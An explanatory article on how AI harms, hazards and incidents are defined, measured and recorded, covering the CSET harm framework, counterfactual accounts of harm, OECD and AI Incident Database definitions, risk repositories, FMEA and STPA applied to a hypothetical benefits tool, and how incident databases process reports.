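# How AI harms are identified, measured and agreed upon for risk assessment

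## Basic concepts of harm, risk and incident

AI risk assessment means finding out what damage an artificial intelligence system has done or could do, how bad it is and how often it happens. Companies do it before releasing a model, regulators use it to decide which applications need rules, and researchers do a version of it afterwards using news stories and court files. The damage ranges from car crashes and wrongful arrests to biased medical decisions and unfair exam grades. Much of the vocabulary comes from older fields, such as product safety, and doesn't fit AI perfectly. For example, two organisations that count "AI incidents" may disagree about whether to include the same near-collision.

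### Five words and a loan

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning system to predict from applicants' records how likely they are to repay a loan, and turns down everyone who scores below a cut-off. The system learned mostly from the files of salaried employees, so it underrates people with irregular incomes, such as freelancers.

That flaw is a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The hazard is already present when the bank switches the system on. Harm is an actual negative effect. In this case, it occurs when a freelancer who would have repaid is refused a loan and borrows the money elsewhere at twice the interest. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, here the wrongful refusal. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm. For example, a clerk who knows the freelancer's business might spot the mistake before the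 letter goes out, so that the bank lends after all.

Risk concerns possible future events. *Name it to tame it*, an undated explainer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes it as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. For the bank, that means how often the score will be wrong about freelancers and how badly a wrongful refusal would harm them. The same hazard can therefore pose very different risks at a bank with three freelance applicants a year and at one with thirty thousand.

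These terms are easily confused. A laboratory test in which the system misjudges fictional freelancers identifies a hazard, but it does not measure the risk, because nobody yet knows how often such people apply. It is also not evidence that anyone has been harmed.

### The CSET AI Harm Framework

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out a framework for sorting real cases. The framework grew out of a year in which CSET's annotators worked through about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Under the framework, a case is an "AI harm" only if it has all four of these elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences, an AI system, and a direct link between the event or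 issue and the system's behaviour.

The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a piece of infrastructure or the natural environment. In the loan case, it is the freelancer. When CSET applies the framework to the AIID, physical and financial harms must involve an entity that somebody could in principle identify. For harms such as discrimination, a describable group is enough. One such group is people with Black-identifying names, because Google searches for those names brought up advertisements for criminal-record checks at higher rates than searches for white-identifying names.

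CSET uses "AI harm" more broadly than the ordinary word "harm", to cover both harm events, in which harm definitely occurred, and harm issues, in which it did not occur but had a reasonable probability of occurring. CSET defines a near miss as a harm issue in which the danger was imminent and only luck or some unusual intervention averted it.

An AI system can be directly linked to a harm without being its only cause. Hoffmann and Frase test for this link by asking whether the harm would still have occurred if the system had not been involved or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. The AI on board had nothing to do with the crash, so the case fails the test. The case of the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 passes, because the car's software was poor at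 classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late. Harm from deliberate misuse can also pass, even when the software works as its makers intended.

The framework lets its users define "AI system," and their definition affects which harms are counted. CSET's own definition excludes rule-based and statistical formulas. It therefore leaves out a widely used equation for kidney function that contained a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients. Doctors relied on the equation for decades, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. The definition would also leave out a bank's mistakes in scoring loans if they came from a classical statistical formula, but would count identical mistakes made with machine learning.

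Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it later: a broken arm, a wrecked car, lost income. Intangible harm, such as unequal treatment, invasion of privacy, psychological harm or damage to a reputation, is not directly observable, though it may have observable consequences. One event often causes both. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a risk-prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The families lost their benefits and many fell into debt, which are tangible harms. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, and that unequal treatment is an intangible harm. A loan applicant whom a system scores lower because of her ethnic origin suffers the same kind of intangible harm, even if she then finds a cheaper loan elsewhere.

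In principle, tangible and intangible harm can each be realised or potential, but CSET stopped making the second distinction for intangible harm. Its annotators found the line between "it happened" and "it could have happened" too blurred, and the news reports had too little detail to settle the matter. This is quite a large concession, since much of the public argument about AI concerns intangible harms such as discrimination and disinformation.

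### Harmed compared with what?

CSET's test for a direct link involves two different questions, whether the harm would have occurred without the system and whether it would have occurred if the system had behaved differently. The bank's clerks might have turned the freelancer down even if the bank had never bought a scoring system, but with a better system she would have her loan. Whether the system harmed her therefore seems to depend on which of these alternatives is compared with what happened.

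Philosophers usually define harm using the counterfactual comparative account, which Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe as the most widely accepted definition. An action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. "Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened without the action.

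Richens and colleagues quantify this by choosing a default action for comparison, which need not be "do nothing". They give each outcome a utility, a number for how well off the person is. The harm is max(0, U* − U), where U is the person's actual utility and U* is the utility she would have had under the default action. If U* is uncertain, they average the harm over its possible values. The max excludes gains, which they total separately as benefit, so a large benefit to one patient does not cancel the harm to another.

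In their medical example, half of all patients with some disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves, so 80% survive. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive here too. Harm is measured against no treatment, with survival counted as 1 and death as 0. Everyone who dies on the first drug would also have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the 20% killed by the second drug would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The second drug also saves more patients who would otherwise have died (0.4 of all patients, against 0.3 for the first). Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both drugs, which is why their survival rates are the same.

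Two loan-scoring systems may approve equally many creditworthy applicants, while one of them turns away people whom the bank's old procedure would have accepted. Overall accuracy would not show this difference. Richens and colleagues stress that outcome statistics alone cannot show what would have happened otherwise. That requires a model of how the action produces the outcome, and without a full model one can at best put an upper bound on the harm. Anyone who infers harm directly from outcome data has assumed such a model, usually without stating it.

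### When something else would have caused the same loss

The counterfactual account gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced the same loss. In a standard example, which Richens and colleagues retell, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice, so on the simple account she did him no harm, which can't be right. Philosophers call this problem preemption, and it can also arise with AI systems. If the scoring system had not refused the freelancer a loan at noon, a clerk working from the same faulty credit file would have refused her at one o'clock. The system's refusal made no difference to the outcome and the clerk never opened the file, so on the simple account neither harmed her, even though she lost the loan.

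Problems like this led the philosopher Ben Bradley to call harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and to recommend dropping the notion. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the phrase but think it is too early to give up, because theorists of causation already have a way to handle preemption. When asking what would have happened otherwise, one may hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The clerk did not actually refuse anybody. If we hold that fixed and remove the system's refusal, the freelancer gets her money, so the refusal did cause her loss. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the robbery by a similar method. They cut the path that runs from Alice's act to Eve's and look only at what Alice did to Bob directly.

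Researchers disagree about which facts an analyst may hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing the paths, which leaves a modeller room to arrange the answer. Richens and colleagues reply in an appendix with a counterexample to the rival definition. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer gone in, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that this second sharpshooter never fired, the rescue would have worked. The definition of Beckers and colleagues therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the officer could not have saved him. Much the same reasoning gave the right answer about the loan. The example seems to show that Beckers and colleagues define harm too broadly. But the alternative requires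 the analyst to decide beforehand which paths matter, and the parties to a real dispute may disagree about exactly that.

Beckers and colleagues add a default utility, the level of well-being that the person could expect. On their definition, an action harms a person only if it leaves her below that level and also causes this outcome rather than a better one. The default separates harming someone from merely not doing her a favour. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who lives partly on tips and could expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The distinction matters for loans, because a wrongful refusal is a harm if people with a good repayment record can expect credit, but only a failure to benefit the applicant if a loan is a favour that a bank may grant or withhold. The size of the harm also depends on the default. *Quantifying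 Harm* (2022), a companion paper by the same three researchers, bases it on the gap between the default utility and the utility of the outcome.

Measuring harm against a default action, as Richens and colleagues do, is risky because the formula always gives zero harm when the agent takes that action. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient turns out to be badly allergic. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm under the formula. Richens and colleagues reasonably answer that the comparison should then be with no treatment, but the formula does not require this. Similarly, a bank that names its own scoring policy as the default can never harm an applicant, under the formula, by following that policy.

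The list of alternatives matters as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, while its driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. The manufacturer says that the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, and that hitting the fence injured Bob less. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved clear. Both can accept the same definition of harm and still disagree about which options the car had. The definition cannot settle this, and Beckers and colleagues do not claim that it can, but it does make the source of the disagreement clear. For the same reason, any figure for AI harm is hard to interpret without its baseline.

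### Two definitions of an AI incident

Organisations that collect cases have to work with shorter definitions than these. The OECD's current wording appears in Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly leads to" harm from a list of four entries. The list covers:

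- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The notes in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) count financial loss as harm to property, so the freelancer's extra interest qualifies. An AI hazard is anything of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

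*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident more loosely, as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. It uses "issue" for harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected.

The word "alleged" matters because the AIID records what public sources report without judging whether each claim is true. The OECD's definition has no such qualifier, but it is broader in another respect. Its "circumstance" can cover a situation that did not begin at a clear moment, and its "development" can cover harm before anyone uses the system, such as copyright infringement when a company trains a model on proprietary material. The AIID requires a specific event or a traceable episode. If a study found that a bank's system had wrongly refused freelancers for years but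 named no individual case, the refusals could well be an incident under the OECD's definition, while the AIID's editors would normally file them as an issue.

The definitions differ most sharply on near misses. Hoffmann and Frase mention a 2016 case in which a self-driving Uber ran a red light and narrowly missed another car, hurting nobody. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, so under the OECD's definition the case is a hazard, not an incident. The AIID lists it as an incident. The CSET framework classes it as a near miss, which makes it an "AI harm" but not a harm event. The number of incidents is therefore zero or one depending on the definition used, even though no one disputes what happened.

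For a narrow escape to enter the AIID, however, Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard worked. The freelancer's refusal is therefore probably a near-harm incident, because the clerk happened to know her. It probably would not be one if the harm had been prevented by a routine second review that the bank had designed for the purpose.

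Both rules can leave dangerous behaviour out of the incident count. Under the OECD's definition, a fleet of cars that runs red lights every week but never hits anyone has no incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor covers such cases by also tracking hazards, but readers then have to check whether a published total includes them. Under the AIID's rule, a company can remove events from the count by building its safeguards into the system. This may be a reasonable reward for good engineering, but it also hides how often the safeguards were needed. Hoffmann and Frase noticed that the AIID and another large collection, the AIAAIC repository, both showed steep growth in incidents but had very different absolute numbers. They thought differing definitions and collection methods were the likely reason.

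In measurement theory, validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A count of records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is a weak measure of AI harm worldwide because, as Hoffmann and Frase point out, the records come mainly from English-language news and probably over-represent newsworthy incidents.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. CSET's annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. For intangible harm, they had to assess cases such as a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball.

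## Listing possible harms before a system is used

Definitions of an incident help only after something has gone wrong. Before an agency starts using a new system, its staff need a list of possible harms so that they know what to prevent and which records to keep. They can merge published lists, examine the system's parts for ways it could fail, or ask the people its decisions will affect. Staff tend to find different harms with each approach.

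### Merging published lists

The largest merged list of risks named by researchers is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) describes how the team built it. In April 2024 they searched a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. These searches, together with reference lists and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Software learned from the reviewers' choices and placed the records most likely to be relevant first. The reviewers stopped after 7,945 records, when relevant ones no longer appeared. They kept 43 documents, and later suggestions brought the total to 74 by the March 2026 version. The team copied the risks from these documents as originally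 presented, which gave 1,725 entries.

To sort the entries, the team started from a taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them, that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022 for language models. They put entries into its categories, looked at what didn't fit, changed the categories and tried again. Entries about security holes, technical failures and races between developers didn't fit at first, so the team changed the taxonomy to include them. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "unequal performance across groups" and "overreliance and unsafe use". The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries. Most of the others were too vague or did not describe a risk at all. A separate taxonomy records who or what causes each risk, whether on purpose, and when. Under that taxonomy, 62% of the risks arise after deployment and only 13% before.

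Such a list mainly helps people avoid overlooking harms. The 74 documents covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the narrowest covered one. The list also helps readers notice when documents use the same word differently. One document uses "privacy" to refer to a model leaking its training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance.

The repository is weaker as a measuring instrument. One person coded each risk, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would sort the risks in the same way. The subdomains also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used them in a survey of experts, notes that an AI helping to make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and the subdomain for weapons. The repository gives no probabilities or severities, and its 1,725 entries come from overlapping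 documents, so a large number of entries for a risk means only that many people have written about it. Slattery and colleagues also left out lists made for a single sector, so a welfare office can learn from the repository that its software may work worse for some groups, but not which groups or why.

### Taking a benefits tool apart

Since the 1940s, engineers have used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to list how each function of a system could fail. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A team lists the functions and their possible failures, looks for the causes of each failure, and traces its effects on the part concerned and on the whole system. The team then scores each failure for severity, expected frequency and difficulty of detection, multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number", and proposes remedies.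 *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by adding failures that start in training data, in staff procedures or with an attacker, and by pairing each failure with signals that could help someone notice it.

Public agencies already use algorithms to set eligibility for benefits, as *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) links such systems to cuts in people's unemployment and healthcare benefits. Suppose a county buys a tool that extracts figures from an application, compares them with wage records and flags applicants who seem to earn too much. A caseworker makes the decision. Part of the analysis might look like this:

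| Function | Failure | Who is affected | Harm | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract income from payslips | Takes a decimal comma for a thousands separator | People with foreign payslips | Refusal over income they never had | Caseworkers' corrections to the figure |
| Estimate current income | Averages earnings over six months | Seasonal workers | Months without the benefit | Refusals overturned on appeal |
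| Match applicant to wage records | Merges two people with the same name | People with common names | Accusation of hiding income | Complaints about an unknown employer |
| Pass the file to a caseworker | Leaves it in the queue | Anyone with an unusual file | Delay and rent arrears | No decision after 30 days |

The row on current income would apply, for example, to a fruit picker who earns $9,000 between June and August and nothing afterwards. In November she applies for a benefit open to anyone with an income below $1,200 in the current month. Her income is zero, so she qualifies, but the tool averages her last six months, arrives at $1,500 and flags her. If the caseworker trusts the flag, the fruit picker gets nothing. The last column matters most for later measurement because it lists what the county should record from the first day. Without a field for the reason an appeal succeeded,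 nobody will be able to find this failure in the files.

Such tables can miss common failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked two tables that hospital teams in England had made for the use of two antibiotics, comparing them with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the kinds of failure involved in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams had listed many ways to give the drug wrongly but had overlooked the possibility of not giving it. The sample is small, and staff don't report everything. The benefits table includes a row for a file that never reaches anybody to avoid the same oversight.

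Shebl and colleagues also object to the risk priority number because the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability gets 192. A failure that scores 8, 3 and 8 gets the same number, although its injury is far worse. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first failure's total but only 24 to the second's. The list of failures can still be useful if the county ignores the product.

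The work also takes time that staff may not have. In a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 analyses. They dropped 7 of the other topics because the participants had no time.

### Harm when every part works

FMEA starts from a failure, but an eligible person can lose a benefit even when the software and staff all do what they are supposed to. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleague John Thomas, addresses such cases by examining who controls what and what information they act on.

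*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it to AI in four steps. The analysts first identify losses, which are violations of something a stakeholder values. Losses can be non-physical, such as the loss of fairness, an example given in *E-LENS* (2025). The county's losses might be an eligible person going without income and some groups waiting longer than others. The analysts then draw a diagram that shows the controllers, what they control and what feedback they receive. In the county, managers set targets for caseworkers, who start or stop payments.

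Placing the tool in this diagram is hard because its role depends on the rules for using it. Rismani and colleagues studied software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Officially it only advises, but if a hospital requires doctors to use it, it constrains their decisions and in effect becomes a controller. The benefits tool would move up the diagram in the same way if caseworkers had to justify in writing every decision to overrule it.

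The analysts take each action in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. Harm can occur because someone takes the action, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, continues it for too long or stops too soon. For example, stopping a payment is unsafe while the claimant's missing document is still in the post. The analysts then look for circumstances that would lead to the unsafe action. Suppose managers see how many cases each caseworker closes per day, but another office handles appeals and never sends the managers the results. The tool correctly reports a missing document, the caseworker follows the rule by stopping the payment and meets the target, and the claimant can't pay her rent. A table of failing functions would probably not include this case.

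Rismani and colleagues add a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use makes the existing safeguards inadequate. For example, the county might extend the tool to housing aid two years later without repeating the analysis.

Evidence that STPA prevents harm is thin. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns reliability, and unfairness is harder to recognise than an outage.

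### Making "unfair treatment" countable

The county can't count "unfair treatment" until it defines it as an event that two people reading the same file would both recognise. One workable definition is that the agency refuses an application, or leaves it undecided for more than 30 days, even though the applicant met the published rules on the day she applied. To apply this definition, a reviewer who has not seen the tool's output re-examines a random sample of files.

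Suppose the sample contains 500 eligible seasonal workers and 2,000 eligible people with steady wages, and the reviewer finds 40 wrongful refusals in each group. The rates are 8% and 2%, so an eligible seasonal worker is four times as likely to be wrongly refused. The reviewer can identify each wrongful refusal from a single file, but has to compare the two groups to see the inequality. The agency must therefore record how people earn their living as well as what it decided.

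Counting successful appeals would take less work than re-examining files. The number of successful appeals is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a harm that nobody observes directly. It is a poor proxy because people who are ill, busy or afraid of the agency may not appeal, and the tool may fail these people most often.

The definition treats the published rules as correct, so applying an unfair rule never counts as an event. It also leaves out the humiliation of being suspected of fraud, and people who decide not to apply after hearing about the tool. Eligibility is a comparatively easy case because decisions can be checked against written rules. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* points out that the outcomes agencies try to predict, such as a family's need for welfare services, often have no consistent definition.

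### Asking the people affected

Claimants know things about a benefits system that engineers don't, such as that the helpline is open only while claimants are at work. Impact assessment, the broader process of identifying a system's benefits, risks and possible remedies, can involve such people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes many templates and checklists for impact assessment ("RAI" is responsible AI).

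*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes two common exercises. In a Futures Wheel, a group writes the system's use in the middle of a board, imagines that it has become widespread and asks what happens next. Consequences that everyone finds plausible go into the first ring, and the group then looks for the consequences of those, up to three rings. For the benefits tool, faster refusals might lead to more appeals, and then to a backlog that delays everybody. In Empathy Mapping, participants pick a person the system affects and fill in what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Afterwards they mark each idea as a benefit, a risk or neutral, group the ideas and propose remedies.

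Empathy Mapping asks participants to imagine an affected person, which takes much less effort than inviting one but is presumably less informative. An earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), did invite affected people, holding workshops with 15 professional artists who used image generators. The researchers asked how the artists worked, showed them a taxonomy of social harms, and discussed which of these the artists expected and how to reduce them. They also interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such generators. They then used all of this in both an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and using the product. Each analysis of a stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. Both methods identified social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, although the team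 had not adapted them for this purpose and knew little about how the model worked internally. However, the same people ran and judged the analyses, and they did not check the results against harms that occurred later.

Collecting public comments is a cheaper way to hear from many people. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a taxonomy of AI harms from discussions on Reddit. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so, according to the paper, harms to older people, women, non-English speakers and marginalised communities are likely to be underrepresented. Many benefit claimants belong to one of these groups.

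### What developers and researchers leave out

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers list in advance with the harms that people later report. The developers' risks came from model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. A keyword search of the 461,181 cards there in July 2024 found sections on risks in 64,116, but 54,448 of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template untouched. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The researchers' risks came from an earlier version of the MIT repository, which had 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The reported harms came from the 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports.

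Rao and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o extract each risk from the cards as a short phrase. On a sample of 50 cards, it agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. GPT-4o then assigned every risk and every incident to one of the repository's seven domains. It did this three times, and the researchers kept a domain that came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks, the result matched the human coding 84% of the time. The repository's own risks kept the labels people had given them. After merging duplicates and checking the results by hand, the researchers also published a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks, but they say the comparison used all 37,401 mentions.

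The table shows the four domains that made up a much larger share of the researchers' risks than of the developers', along with each domain's share of the incidents.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

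Developers wrote mainly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). These domains account for 27% and 24% of the incidents, so developers had reason to focus on them. Misinformation made up 10% of developers' mentions, less than 10% of researchers' mentions, and 13% of incidents.

Developers' model cards mostly left out the harms of people using AI against other people. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents, including deepfake videos that cheated immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Even a card that touches on the subject may not help much. One developer warns that its text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", but doesn't explain who might be hurt or how. Developers may omit these harms partly because a card describes a model, and they can't know what strangers will do with it. That excuse is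 weaker for privacy harms, since developers choose the training data.

Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers, too, have a blind spot for misuse and misinformation, but the evidence for this is much weaker. For misuse, the gap is between 17%, which was coded by people, and 22%, which was coded by GPT-4o. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it matched the human labels for 83% of the risks. Its most common disagreement was assigning a risk to misuse when people had put it elsewhere, which happened with 32 risks, about 3% of the total. They argue that many of these were not errors because the categories overlap. That is fair, but this tendency could still account for part of the five-point gap.

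The study also treats the news inconsistently. Rao and colleagues speak of a blind spot when incidents of a harm outnumber predictions of it, but when predictions outnumber incidents, as with socioeconomic harm, they call the researchers forward-looking, because slow and diffuse harms seldom make the news. That explanation is plausible, but if slow harms are missing from the news, then all other harms, including fraud, make up an inflated share of the incidents reported there.

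Other collections of public reports give different pictures, and there is no neutral record of harm against which to check the experts' lists. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined problematic conversations with AI agents from the deploying companies' point of view and found misinformation to be the most common hazard. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) finds that most reported incidents harm people who were not using the system, usually because somebody else misused it or used it without telling them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses the same MIT taxonomy to investigate whether coverage also depends on where a newspaper is published and on its politics.

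Copying is another difficulty. On Hugging Face, 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, often, it seems, because developers who adapt a model keep its original card. One team's worry can therefore be counted hundreds of times. Rao and colleagues give the same overall percentages for their consolidated catalogue as for the full set of mentions, so it is hard to tell how much the copying matters.

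The study shows that model cards rarely warn of fraud and that most contain no warnings at all. It can't show how common any harm is. Because it doesn't link particular cards to later incidents, it also doesn't show whether developers who listed a risk were more likely to prevent it.

### Language models as assistants

A language model might help experts notice whole categories of harm they would otherwise overlook. Govers and colleagues tested this in ten workshops with 54 people. Participants listed the effects of either a companion chatbot or a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half of the teams had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that could suggest ideas, group them and retrieve real incidents. Five raters with a background in law or AI engineering then scored every idea.

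For the chatbot, the assisted teams listed 96 risks and the unassisted teams listed 80. The raters found the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe. For the kidney system, the assisted teams listed 46 risks and the unassisted teams listed 42. The assisted teams' risks were more specific to that system, but no more plausible or severe. So the assistant helped most where the participants already understood the subject.

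The assistant's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do, while the risks people identified themselves were more often systemic and long-term. For a benefits tool, that might mean the assistant suggests many risks about misread documents and few about claimants who give up applying. Some participants relied on the assistant to fill gaps when time was short, and one admitted that the team then became "less critical of what the tool said".

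These results need some caution. Each of the ten workshops used a different combination of system, brainstorming method and assistance, so only one team tried each. The raters were not kidney specialists. They scored only the ideas that teams put on the board, so the scores can't reveal a harm that every team missed. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the models of late 2026, which may have more knowledge of transplants.

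Tests on engineering methods have a related weakness. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models complete STPA tasks with high accuracy, judged against analyses that engineers and researchers had made. A model can score well on such a test and still miss whatever the engineers overlooked. For FMEA, the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that language models speed up drafting and suggest new failures, but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the scores.

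An assistant can also introduce its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) describes how the makers of a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors and someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis.

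## Incident databases and what they record

Once a system is in use, assessors can compare their list of possible harms with the harms people have reported. Laws require companies to report only a narrow range of these harms, so most research relies on public databases of news stories. Three well-known databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AIAAIC repository.

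### How a court filing becomes an entry

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. Atherton and McGregor use this case several times in their guide for AIID editors (current version October 2026).

An event reaches the AIID when somebody submits a source about it, usually a news article. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions up to the first half of 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors submit articles they come across, though some use keyword alerts or look for foreign coverage with Google Translate.

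The submitted article becomes a "report". An editor then decides whether it supports an "incident ID", the editors' own short account of one event. The editor has to answer yes to five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can one tell that an AI system was involved?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Did it harm someone or something, or nearly do so?
- Is the evidence adequate?

The motion counts as an incident because the firm submitted it to a court, where the errors burdened the judge and the other parties. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, editors would normally treat them as a product error. Many stories about AI don't meet all the criteria. An outage that annoys thousands of chatbot users doesn't count as harm unless it interrupts something like emergency care. If ordinary faulty access controls in a company's AI project expose staff data, the story doesn't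 qualify because no AI system caused the leak.

Before creating a record, the editor searches the database for the same event under the names of the firm, the case and the court. If the event is already there, the editor adds the new article to the existing record. Articles about later developments, such as a fine or an apology, also go in that record, because these count as "responses" to the incident rather than new incidents.

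The editor then fills in the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, along with the systems involved. In the bankruptcy case, the record lists Sullivan & Cromwell as the deployer and the participants in the proceedings as the harmed parties. It also tags the firm "law firms" so that researchers can find similar cases. If no source identifies the AI tool, the record names no developer, because editors may not guess one from the firm's clients or a chatbot's popularity. Totals for individual AI companies therefore leave out cases where nobody identified the model's developer. Editors also replace the names of private victims with descriptions such as "elderly scam victims" when the names add nothing.

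The incident date is the day the firm filed the motion, even if newspapers reported it weeks later. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, checks both against the source and publishes the record.

The AIID records allegations without ruling on them, so its editors put "allegedly" or "reportedly" in an incident's title while a claim is in dispute. They can state the event directly once the company has admitted it or a court has made a finding, but a settlement without an admission is not enough. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify the record or remove it. A count of entries is therefore a count of reasonably well-sourced claims, some of which may turn out to be wrong.

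### Automated detection at the OECD

Software selects the entries in the OECD's monitor, without a human editor. According to the OECD, the material comes from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles and fills in the country, type of harm and severity rating. Finally, software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model assesses whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD does not check whether the articles are true.

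The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. It is likely to treat later articles as a separate event, which is a serious weakness because lawsuits and investigations often take months. Mengesha and colleagues also found that the filters let through stories about general trends rather than particular incidents.

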